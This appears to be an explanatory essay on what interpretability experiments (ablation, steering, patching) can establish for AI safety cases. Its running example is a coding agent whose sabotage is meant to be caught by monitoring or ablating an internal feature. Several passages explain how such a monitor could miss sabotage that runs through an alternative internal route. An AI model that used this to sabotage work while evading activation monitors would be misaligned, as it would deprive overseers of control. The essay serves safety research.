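# Necessary, sufficient or contributing: what ablation and steering experiments can support in AI safety arguments

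## Background: model components, interventions and safety cases

Ablation and steering are experiments on the internals of a trained neural network. In an ablation, a researcher removes the contribution of one part of the network and observes how the network's behaviour changes. In steering, the researcher adds a signal to the network while it runs. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its outputs. AI safety motivates much of the work in this field. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer.

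Ablation and steering experiments could supply evidence for a safety argument. Such an argument may depend on a claim about a single internal part of a model, for example that the model cannot sabotage its developer's work unless a particular internal signal becomes active. Judging this claim requires some knowledge of how language models compute and how safety arguments are structured.

### The residual stream and the logits

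Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two stages. In the attention stage, several attention heads work in parallel to move information between positions in the text, such as from an earlier token's vector to a later one's. In the second stage, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately, using units called neurons.

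Neither stage overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this running sum the centre of their account of transformers and called it the residual stream. After n layers the residual stream at a given token is

zₙ = z₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

where z₀ is the token's initial vector, a₁ is the output of the first attention stage, m₁ is the output of the first MLP, and so on. The attention terms split further, because the output of an attention stage is itself the sum of the outputs of its heads. A component, in what follows, is any part of the network whose output a researcher can change separately: a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or one of the directions described below.

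At the end of the stack, the model rescales the sum and multiplies it by a matrix to produce one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities for the next token. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model with prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". On that prompt, a model that has learned the fact gives "baseball" a higher logit than "basketball". If the rescaling factor is held at its value from the run, each component's output contributes separately to the "baseball" logit, and the contributions add up. One head might add 3 while an MLP layer subtracts 1.

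This decomposition is exact for a completed run, but it does not predict what the model would do without one of the components, because removing a component changes the residual stream that later components take as input. Elhage and colleagues describe layers as "reading" from the stream and "writing" to it, both by matrix multiplication. What a component adds stays in the sum unless a later component adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

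Elhage and colleagues found a small mechanism in two-layer models that shows this dependence. In the text A B C A B, the right next token is C. A head in the first layer adds to each position information about the token just before it, so the position of C carries information about B. At the second B, a head in the second layer attends to that position and raises the logit for C. Removing the first head leaves the second with no such information to match, even if the first head's own output had little direct effect on the logit for C. Later components can also partly compensate for the removal, an effect known as self-repair, which McGrath and colleagues measured.

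### Directions in activation space

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while it runs. In a large model, the residual stream at one token consists of thousands of activations. Most of them don't stand for a single concept, and individual neurons often respond to several concepts that seem unrelated. One proposed reason is crowding. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by having concepts share dimensions.

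Researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors in the same space as the activations. The strength of a direction in a given activation is the projection of that activation onto the direction. The linear representation hypothesis, which says that concepts correspond to directions, has a good deal of experimental support but also some clear counterexamples. Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

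The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average activation from another. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues ran chat models on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. They averaged the activations over each set, at a given layer and token position, and took the difference. Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, with a harmful average of (5, 5) and a harmless average of (2, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so scaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with activation (4, 3) then has a strength of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8 along this direction, compared with 2 for the harmless average.

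The result includes any systematic difference between the two sets, even one unrelated to the concept, such as length or subject matter. A direction found this way is an estimate that changes with the prompts. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) derived a direction for one behaviour of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, then derived a second from a complementary set of prompts. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means exactly the same direction.

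Unlike a difference of averages, a sparse autoencoder does not require the researcher to know in advance which concept to look for. It is a small separate network that learns a set of directions, several times more numerous than the activation's dimensions, and is trained to rebuild each of a model's activations from only a few of them. The training objective penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total strength of the directions in use. Researchers then label each direction by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Sparse autoencoders have recovered millions of directions from language models, many of them much easier to interpret than single neurons.

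Autoencoders also have faults that make a single direction less reliable as a warning sign. Barez and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a general direction fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific direction activates instead. A direction labelled "deception" could therefore fail to activate on a particular kind of deception. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can also produce a different set of directions.

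The word "feature" is used for directions of both origins. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict the presence of a concept and to causally affect how the model expresses it. They add that a direction that can steer a model towards or away from refusal need not be the only internal representation of refusal, or a complete one. Deception may be even harder to capture with a single direction. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of detectors that check a model's activations for signs of sabotage, cites recent findings that models may represent different forms of deception differently, or along many directions at once.

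### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative and letting the rest of the run proceed. The replacement may be zero, an average over many prompts, or the component's own output on another prompt. With the Honus Wagner prompt, a researcher might replace one attention layer's output with its output on a prompt about a different athlete, then record how far the logit for "baseball" falls. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation because the effect varied a lot between replacements.

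Ablating a direction is more selective. The researcher measures the direction's strength in the activation and subtracts exactly that much of it:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here x is the activation and r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. In the two-dimensional example, ablation changes the activation from (4, 3) to (1.12, −0.84). This sets its strength along the direction to zero and leaves the component at right angles to the direction unchanged. Zero is not always a neutral value. The average strength for harmless prompts was 2, so this ablation moves the activation to a point that harmless prompts may seldom reach.

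Steering instead adds a multiple of the direction. Adding the full difference (3, 4) to (4, 3) gives (7, 7) and raises the strength from 4.8 to 9.8. Google's Gemma 7B normally lists three benefits of yoga for physical health when asked. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to its activations, it declined to answer on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

Researchers often test the same direction with both steering and ablation. When Jalal-Kamali added the direction to Llama's activations, the behaviour being studied rose from 0% to 86% of responses. Ablating the direction cut the behaviour's natural rate by more than half. A random direction of the same length changed nothing, which is an important control because a large enough push in any direction can disturb a model. A claim that the behaviour depends on this one direction would have to explain why some of the behaviour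 remained after ablation.

In patching, a researcher records a component's activation on one prompt and copies it into the model's run on another. If copying a head's output from a prompt about a basketball player into the Honus Wagner run makes "basketball" more likely relative to "baseball", the head's output carries some information about the sport. Researchers usually call one run clean and the other corrupted. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run is noising, and copying a clean activation into the corrupted run is denoising. Ablating a component by replacing its activation with one from another prompt is the same operation as noising.

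The usual measure is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes. Suppose "baseball" leads by 4 in the Wagner run and trails by 4 in the basketball run, a gap of 8. A patch that reduces the lead from 4 to 2 closes a quarter of that gap. The measure is convenient, but Barez and colleagues point out that it can exceed 1 if a patch overshoots, or be negative if a patch pushes the output the wrong way.

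### Safety cases and their subclaims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other safety-critical industries adopted them later, and since 2024 they have drawn wide interest from developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks. A safety case can take considerable work to produce. Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 took six months and information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). The 60-page report covers nine representative pathways to catastrophic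 harm.

Many safety cases separate claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a claim as a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence as material such as a test result, and an argument as the reasoning that connects the two. The top-level claim is usually too broad to test, so the case breaks it into subclaims. For an aircraft's control system, the subclaims concern its parts, the processes behind it and its operating conditions, and engineers can check them against a specification. A language model has no such specification. Its developers discover what it can do after training it, and they cannot trace most of its behaviour to parts with known functions. Lee and colleagues nevertheless include mechanistic findings among the kinds of evidence an AI safety case may use.

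It is easy to leave out the argument that connects evidence to a safety claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for omitting this argument between its evidence and the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. The same mistake is easy to make with interpretability results. An ablation produces a number for a particular set of prompts and a particular replacement value, so using that number to support a claim about a model in use requires further argument.

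A subclaim can come to concern a single feature in a few ordinary steps. Imagine a company that wants to use a model as a coding agent in its own research. The top-level claim is that the model will not cause serious harm there through sabotage. The company cannot show that the model would never try, so it claims instead that staff will stop any attempt in time. That claim needs several others beneath it:

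- Every attempt at sabotage raises feature F above a set threshold.
- A monitor checks F throughout each session and alerts staff when it crosses the threshold.
- Staff can halt the model before the damage is done.

The last two claims are about software and people, and the company can test them by ordinary means. The first is a monitoring claim, which means it claims that a behaviour never occurs unless a given feature is visibly active. If it is false, the monitor can work perfectly and still miss the attempt. A safety case sketch that Anthropic published in 2024 contains a very similar claim.

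UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between using interpretability to detect misalignment and using it to remove misalignment. A safety case can also rely on removal. For example, a company might ablate F in the deployed model and claim that the model can no longer carry out sabotage. That claim depends on F being necessary for sabotage, whereas the monitor depends on F being visible whenever sabotage happens.

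In both cases the company simplifies when it calls F "the sabotage feature". Simplifications are normal in engineering, but *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) says that a safety case should identify its simplifications and show that each is true enough for the decision at hand. For F, the natural evidence is an ablation that stops sabotage in test scenarios, perhaps together with a steering experiment that induces it. Such results show that F can affect sabotage under the test conditions. They don't show whether the model could commit sabotage through another mechanism on untested prompts, or whether F would be active strongly enough for the monitor to detect it every time. The question is therefore which subclaims about a component these experiments can support, and over what range of inputs.

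## Deciding which causal claim a safety argument needs

The sentence "the model needs feature F for sabotage" can mean that ablating F eliminates sabotage, that ablating F makes it rarer, or that F is always active when sabotage occurs. One of these claims can be true of a model when the others are false, so anyone making a safety argument has to choose between them before choosing an experiment.

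### Necessary, sufficient and contributing components

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour does not occur without it, over a stated set of inputs and under a stated intervention. It is sufficient if supplying it produces the behaviour, over a stated set of contexts. It is a contributor if it changes how often or how strongly the behaviour occurs but is neither necessary nor sufficient.

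The behaviour has to be something a researcher can score. "Sabotage", for example, might be defined as "inserting a fault into code that then passes review". If the score is a matter of degree, the definition also needs a threshold. If an ablation lowers the probability of a faulty line from 60% to 2%, the behaviour has stopped under a 5% threshold but not under a 1% threshold.

Published definitions of necessity are often looser than "the behaviour does not occur without the component". *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024), a study of how GPT-2 completes syllogisms, counts a circuit (a group of components that together carry out a task) as necessary if ablating its attention heads lowers performance. Barez and colleagues use both standards in one survey: in the main text, ablation must degrade the behaviour, and in the appendix, it must make the behaviour disappear. By the looser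 standard, nearly every component that matters to the behaviour is necessary, although most of them are contributors in the terms used here.

The inputs and the intervention are also part of the claim. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that a patching result holds only for the distribution of prompts used to obtain it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that a reported score is an average over a population of inputs and a population of interventions, so changing either one changes the claim. In one of Asiaee's examples, the test swaps each of several internal variables with a probability of 0.1. Raising that probability to 0.5 makes the test much more severe, although the score keeps the same name.

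The difference between "on average" and "in every case" matters most for safety. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as

necessity = 1 − (average performance with the component ablated) / (average performance of the intact model)

Suppose a model commits sabotage in all 1,000 test scenarios before an ablation and in 50 of them afterwards, giving a score of 0.95. The ablation may have cut the chance of sabotage to 5% in every scenario, or it may have stopped sabotage completely in 950 scenarios and done nothing in the other 50. In the second case, anyone who works out what the 50 have in common can get sabotage every time. Barez and colleagues have a separate measure, behavioural coverage, which is the share of inputs on which the ablation has at least some minimum effect. It helps to distinguish the two cases.

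More testing makes the average more precise but never establishes what happens in every case. Estimating an average to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 tests, by a standard bound that Asiaee uses. If none of those tests ended in sabotage, a binomial calculation would still allow a true rate as high as about 1 in 6,000 on prompts of the same kind, and it would give no bound for prompts of a different kind.

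### Two meanings of sufficiency

Researchers use the word "sufficient" for two different experiments. In one, they add the component to a run in which the rest of the model works normally. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, calls an activation sufficient in this sense if patching it from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in" shifts the output from "Rome" towards "Paris".

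The other experiment switches off everything except the chosen components. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model trained on proteins, did this by setting all other components to zero and checking whether the chosen subset reproduced the behaviour. Barez and colleagues base their sufficiency score on this version. The score is the share of the original performance that remains when only the chosen components are active. In their appendix, they propose to test the same property with the first experiment, by copying the component's activation into a corrupted run.

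Copying a component's output into another run and ablating every other component can give different results about whether that component is sufficient for a behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit for "Prize". Copying the neuron's output into a run on random words produces "Prize", because that output already reflects the information the head supplied. If every other component is ablated, however, the neuron receives information only about "Peace" and does not respond. The opposite can also happen. If component A produces a behaviour unless component B suppresses it, A produces the behaviour when it is the only active component, but not in a normal run where B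 is active.

A company deploys the whole model, so "sufficient" here has the first meaning, and "sufficient in isolation" refers to the second. Sufficiency in isolation is useful evidence about how a model produces a behaviour, but Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient in isolation at once. They also report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

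### An OR circuit and an AND circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda explain patching with two toy circuits, which show how a component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it, or the reverse. In each circuit, components A and B feed component C, and the behaviour occurs when C is on.

| A | B | C in the OR circuit | C in the AND circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | off |
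| on | off | on | off |
| off | on | on | off |
| on | on | on | on |

In the OR circuit, when A and B are both off, switching on either one turns C on, so each is sufficient. When both are on, switching off either one leaves C on, so neither is necessary. In the AND circuit, when both are on, switching off either one turns C off, so each is necessary. When both are off, switching on only one leaves C off, so neither is sufficient.

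These conclusions depend on the test prompts. If B is off on every prompt, A is necessary in the OR circuit over those prompts. If B is on in every prompt, A is sufficient in the AND circuit. In either case, a researcher who varies only A would find it both necessary and sufficient, and could not tell which circuit the model contains.

A component can contribute to a behaviour without being necessary or sufficient for it. Suppose behaviour C occurs when at least two of three parts are on. A is one of these parts, and the other two are each on half the time, independently. C then occurs 75% of the time when A is on and 25% of the time when A is off. A makes a large difference, and its necessity score is 1 − 0.25/0.75, or about 0.67, but C can occur without A and can fail to occur with it.

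Neural networks can easily implement OR and AND circuits. ReLU, a common operation in MLP layers, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) is an OR circuit, and ReLU(x + y − 1) is an AND circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) built the OR circuit into a one-layer transformer and tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on it. Two recovered only one of the two inputs, and the third recovered neither.

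Components that add varying amounts to the residual stream can be sufficient to change an answer without being necessary for it. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching and ablation measure different quantities. For example, a model might give one answer when a score is positive and another when it is negative. The score starts at −3 and two components add to it. On prompt P each component adds 4, for a total of 5. On prompt Q each adds 1, for a total of −1. Copying either component's output from P into the run on Q raises the score to 2 and flips the answer. Removing either component lowers P's score to 1 and Q's to −2, which flips neither answer. Patching measures the difference between a component's outputs on the two prompts, here 3, while ablation measures its whole output on one prompt. Either component is therefore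 sufficient to change the answer on Q, but neither is necessary for the answer on P, even though both are active on both prompts and no later component compensates for the loss.

### Matching the claim to its use

Safety arguments use components in at least four ways, and each way needs a different claim.

| Use | Claim it needs | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor F and alert staff | In the unmodified model, F is above the alarm threshold whenever the behaviour occurs | One case of the behaviour with F below the threshold |
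| Remove F before deployment | F is necessary for the behaviour, under the ablation that the company will deploy | One case of the behaviour in the ablated model |
| Add a direction to secure good behaviour | The direction, at the chosen strength, is sufficient for good behaviour in every deployment context | One context in which the steered model misbehaves |
| Explain what drives the behaviour | F, alone or with other named components, produces the behaviour in the intact model | Evidence that other components account for the behaviour and F's activity makes no difference to it |

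A company that removes F deploys the ablated model, so its claim is about that model. The company does not need to know how the intact model produces sabotage. The claim would hold even if the ablation worked by disrupting something unrelated to F's label.

Steering is similar in that the direction need not be one the model normally uses for good behaviour. But the company does need to know what other conditions the steering depends on. Suppose a direction makes a model give honest answers only when the model has also retrieved the right facts. This is an AND circuit, and the direction will look sufficient in any test where the facts are always available.

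An explanation needs more care than the other uses, because ablating components one at a time can give the wrong answer. In an OR circuit where components A and B are both active, removing either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher might conclude that neither drives the behaviour. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls this problem overdetermination and argues that the usual interventions systematically miss such causes. The correct explanation is that A and B are each sufficient and that the behaviour needs at least one of them. Showing this requires ablating both at once.

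### Why a monitoring claim is not a necessity claim

A monitoring claim is that, in the unmodified model, F is above some threshold t whenever the behaviour occurs. A necessity claim is that the behaviour does not occur when F is ablated. Either claim can be true without the other.

If sabotage depends on an OR circuit whose two parts always switch on together, a monitor on part A catches every case, but ablating A prevents none of them because part B alone is enough to cause sabotage. A failed ablation is therefore no evidence against the monitor. Information can also be easy to read from a model's activations without mattering much to what the model does. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues found that how accurately a classifier can extract a property from activations is not correlated with how important that property is to the model's task.

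The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose a model can commit sabotage by two routes, and only one of them passes through F. If all 500 test scenarios trigger the route through F, ablating F stops sabotage in all 500. If an unfamiliar prompt in deployment then triggers the other route, F stays inactive and the monitor raises no alarm. The ablation gave no information about this second route because none of the test prompts triggered it.

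The two claims are logically linked, but the link is too weak to support a monitor. If F is necessary on every possible input, so that setting it to zero always stops the behaviour, then F must be nonzero at some point in any run where the behaviour occurs. Otherwise the ablation would change nothing and the behaviour would continue. This does not guarantee that F exceeds the alarm threshold t. If a strength of 0.1 is enough for sabotage and t is 1, every case can pass unnoticed. If the ablation sets F to an average value of 2 instead of zero, the guarantee is only that F differs from 2 at some point in the run.

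The direct way to test a monitoring claim is to look for cases where the unmodified model shows the behaviour while F is low. A useful monitor must also leave most sessions unflagged. A feature that is active on all text satisfies the monitoring claim, but staff would have to investigate every session.

### The causal ladder

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers often describe their results in stronger terms than their evidence supports. *Position* sorts causal questions using the causal ladder, a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrates its three rungs with refusal.

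The lowest rung is association. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse a request, this supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. The middle rung is intervention. If replacing those activations changes the rate of refusal over a set of prompts, they affect refusal under the tested conditions. They may not be the only mechanism, and the result may not hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). The top rung is the counterfactual, which concerns one particular event, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. Evidence from one rung is not enough to answer a question on a higher rung.

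Joshi and colleagues place patching on the middle rung. A typical patching experiment shows that changing a set of components S shifts the model's output on average. Researchers often describe S as the mechanism for the behaviour, which implies that S is necessary and that nothing else does the same job. The experiment establishes neither, since another set of components might be equally sufficient, as in the simplest case, an OR circuit. Joshi and colleagues argue that necessity belongs on the top rung, because calling S necessary means that a particular output would have been different without it.

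In one study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, the wording of 53.5% of the usable claims allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). Excusing claims flagged only for conventional phrases such as "the circuit" lowered the share to 47%. One recurring pattern was describing an ablation result as showing that a component is "necessary".

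The figures are a rough guide. Claude Opus 4.5 made the initial classifications, and agreement among seven language models on the strength of each claim was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The classification rules also partly determine the figures, because they put ablation on the middle rung and the word "necessary" on the top one. A paper can therefore be flagged even if it defines "necessary" to mean that ablation lowers average performance. Joshi and colleagues say they measured how readers might take the wording, and that the underlying findings may be sound.

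### Rerunning the same prompt

Ablation can arguably support counterfactual claims, the top rung of the ladder of causation, because researchers can run a neural network on the same prompt again with one component changed. In medicine, nobody can observe how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it.

Pearl's procedure for answering a counterfactual question has three steps. Abduction infers the background conditions behind the observed event, action changes the variable of interest, and prediction calculates the result under those same conditions. Joshi and colleagues apply this to a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have answered if its layer-5 activation had been the one from "The Colosseum is in". They argue that patching carries out the action but lacks the structural model that the other two steps require.

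For a network, though, the structural model is available. McGrath and colleagues treat the network's computation as a causal graph in which each variable is a fixed function of earlier ones. Asiaee observes that such a network is deterministic, so the input and the intervention together fix the output. Abduction therefore amounts to keeping the prompt, and prediction to running the remaining layers. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) carries out all three steps on MLPs slightly differently, by changing the input and running the unchanged network.

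The reply rebuts part of the argument. Joshi and colleagues define S as necessary for a single input if setting S to zero changes the observed output. Two runs of the model are enough to determine exactly whether this is true, provided the researcher reuses the same random numbers when the model samples its words randomly. An agent that exchanges messages with people or websites is harder to replay, because there is no record of how they would have responded after the agent's first changed action.

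Even perfect replay shows only the effect of changing a vector, whereas a safety argument is usually about a concept. A researcher can give an exact answer to "Would the model have sabotaged the code if it had not been trying to deceive the reviewer?" only if they know which change to the activations removes the attempt to deceive and nothing else. Joshi and colleagues are right on this point, since a direction can mix several concepts and different directions can fit the same evidence. The phrase "without F" is also incomplete, because setting F to zero, replacing it with an average and holding later components at their original values are different counterfactuals. Running the network gives an exact result for each, but the results may differ.

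Claims about all inputs or all mechanisms are harder to support. In their classification rules, Joshi and colleagues also use "necessary" to mean that no alternative achieves the same behaviour. Rerunning one prompt cannot establish this, because the model might use another route on a different prompt. Researchers cannot rerun every prompt either, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the choice of inputs part of the causal model, so a question about a component's effect is well specified only relative to the chosen inputs. An exact result on 500 sabotage scenarios applies only to those scenarios, and extending it to deployment requires a reason to think that the model will not use other routes there.

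The monitoring claim shows this difficulty most clearly. It is on the lowest rung of the ladder because it is only a claim that sabotage and a high value of F occur together. Stating it requires no intervention or counterfactual, and a single observed counterexample can refute it. But it is still very hard to establish, because it covers every case of sabotage that the model might ever produce, including cases no one has yet elicited.

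## Removing a component to test whether it is necessary

The result of an ablation test depends on what replaces the component and how many layers the ablation covers. It also means little unless the model still works normally in other respects.

### Choosing the replacement value

Later layers receive some value in place of the component's output, even if that value is zero. In the table, c(x) is the component's output on prompt x, h is an activation, and v is a direction of length 1.

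| Ablation | Replacement | Effect on the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 in place of c(x) | Removes everything the component adds, including any constant part, and can give later layers inputs unlike any in training |
| Mean | The average of c over a set of reference prompts | Keeps what the reference prompts have in common and removes what varies between them |
| Resampling | c(x′), where x′ is a random other prompt | Gives later layers a realistic value with information about the wrong prompt |
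| Counterfactual | c(x*), where x* differs from x only in the detail under study | Changes that detail and keeps the rest |
| Optimal | The constant that keeps the ablated model's output closest to the intact model's | Disturbs later layers as little as a constant can |
| Directional | h − (h·v)v in place of h | Sets the strength along v to zero and leaves every direction at right angles to v alone |

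Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance. It can delete information about the prompt that later layers need, which is the effect that matters for necessity. It can also "spoof" those layers, either by making them treat the prompt as a different one or by giving them a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Zero ablation has a reputation for producing such unfamiliar combinations. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing a component irrelevant to a task can push relevant ones outside their normal range, because all components share the residual stream.

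Li and Janson measured how much the choice of replacement matters in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median attention head or MLP layer, optimal ablation did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. None of these replacements contains information about the prompt, so the extra damage from the other three methods came from spoofing.

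The choice of replacement value can reverse a conclusion. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, identified 12 influential neurons in a small Qwen model answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the gap between the logits of the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the influential neurons' values with those from other capital-city questions also had almost no effect. These neurons had a typical magnitude of 2.53 and varied between questions by only about 0.12. They supplied a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, and Yavuz found no evidence that they held information about any particular city.

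Resampling from similar prompts cannot detect information that all the prompts share, such as the fact that every question is about a capital. Mean ablation has the same limitation, which could be serious in a safety test. Suppose feature F has strength 5 in every sabotage scenario and 0 elsewhere. If the researcher averages over sabotage scenarios alone, the replacement value is 5, so the ablation changes nothing and F looks unnecessary. The reference prompts need to include cases without the behaviour. Optimal ablation can fail in the same way, since the constant that best preserves the model's output on sabotage scenarios may also be 5.

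A claim that a model needs certain information should hold under several replacements for the ablated component's output, because a single replacement may have its effect through spoofing, which means passing misleading information to later parts of the model. A company that deploys an ablated model only needs to test the replacement it deploys.

The code must also remove the intended component. In GPT-2, each attention layer joins the outputs of its heads and multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing implementation that zeroed a head-sized slice of the result after this mixing, which removes a little of every head's output. Huang compared it with a corrected version that zeroes the slice before mixing. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects under the two versions had a correlation of only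 0.057, and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads.

### One layer or all layers

Ablating a direction at one layer can fail because a later layer writes it back. Suppose the activation at layer 10 has a strength of 4 along a direction v, and a researcher sets that strength to zero. The information the model used to compute v may still be present in other directions or at other token positions. If an MLP at layer 15 uses it to add 3 along v, every later layer receives an activation with a strength of 3 along v, and the behaviour may survive even though the model still depends on v.

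*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports ablations on Ouro, a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. Ablating the direction for a concept in the prompt left 71% of Ouro's answers unchanged. Restricting the ablation to the second loop left all 42 answers unchanged, because later loops derived the concept again. Removing ten directions in the second loop left only 6 of the 42 answers unchanged, because the later loops could not rebuild the larger set.

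Arditi and colleagues ablate a direction at every layer and token position, both before and after each attention stage, so that the model cannot use it again. Editing the weights has the same effect. If W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream and v is the unit vector along the direction, replacing W with W − vvᵀW prevents it from writing anything along v. Doing this to every such matrix and output bias makes the ablation permanent.

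Ablating v at all layers tests whether the model needs it anywhere, but doesn't show at which layers. It also disrupts any other use a layer makes of the same direction. For methods that estimate a separate direction for each layer, the order of estimation matters too, because an intervention at one layer changes the activations at all later ones. *LEACE* (2023), which describes a method for erasing a concept, therefore estimates what to remove one layer at a time, using activations from which it has already erased the concept at earlier layers.

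Even when nothing writes v back, the information may survive in other directions. This is the main objection to single-direction ablation in *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026). A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Jiang trained small models on tasks such as tracking bracket nesting depth, removed the direction a probe used, and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was as accurate as the old one in every case Jiang checked this way. Jiang illustrates this with a model that stores a value y twice, as (y, y). Removing the first coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second. The model's accuracy may collapse or stay the same, depending on which copy the later layers use.

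A stronger test is to train a probe, remove its direction, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance. Removing all of those directions eliminated 71% and 89% of two pretrained models' accuracy, while removing equally many random directions eliminated less than 3%. In one of the models, ablating a single direction had lowered accuracy on one task by 0.02%, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the model did not need the information.

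Jiang's title says that single-direction ablation "is not a necessity test", which is right for claims about whether a model needs certain information. Showing that a model cannot deceive a reviewer without representing the deception requires removing every usable copy of that information, including any that a linear probe cannot find. Ablating a single direction can still test the narrower claim that the behaviour stops when that direction is absent.

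### Controls

Ablating almost anything disturbs a model somewhat, so the usual control is to ablate a random direction of the same length. This is a weak comparison in a space with thousands of dimensions. Activations at the middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 dimensions and a median length of about 12. The component of such an activation along a random direction would typically be about 0.13, so ablating that direction removes very little. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), the learned direction accounted for 1.6% to 4.8% of the variation in activations, compared with 0.05% to 0.26% for the average random direction.

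A better control removes as much as the real ablation does. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) rescales each random removal so that, at every token, it is the same size as the removal along the tested direction. Removing the tested direction had an effect of 15.2 percentage points, while removing each of 20 random directions had an average effect of −1.9, and none came close to 15.2. Using many random directions also shows how much the effect varies by chance.

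Another possible control is to ablate a direction that has failed a quality check. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied how often models abandon a correct answer for a wrong one when the user objects. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, ablating a fitted direction at every layer reduced this rate from 17.8% to 13.0%, a fall of 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3). In a smaller Qwen model, ablating a direction that had failed their validation test produced no clear change. This control offers limited support because it was run in a different model and its confidence interval was wide enough to include a fall of 4.8 points.

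Aamir and Bin Adil also checked for broken text. Their Llama 3.1 8B runs ended in repetitive loops 13% of the time, equally often with and without the ablation. If the loops had occurred only in ablated runs, they could have been mistaken for a change in behaviour.

A further check is whether unrelated abilities survive the ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) identified circuits of attention heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five models. Ablating a task's own circuit usually hurt performance on that task more than ablating a random set of components of the same size and type. But ablating another task's circuit hurt performance nearly as much, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points for one method of finding circuits and 5.4 for another. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP layers, which the models need for almost everything.

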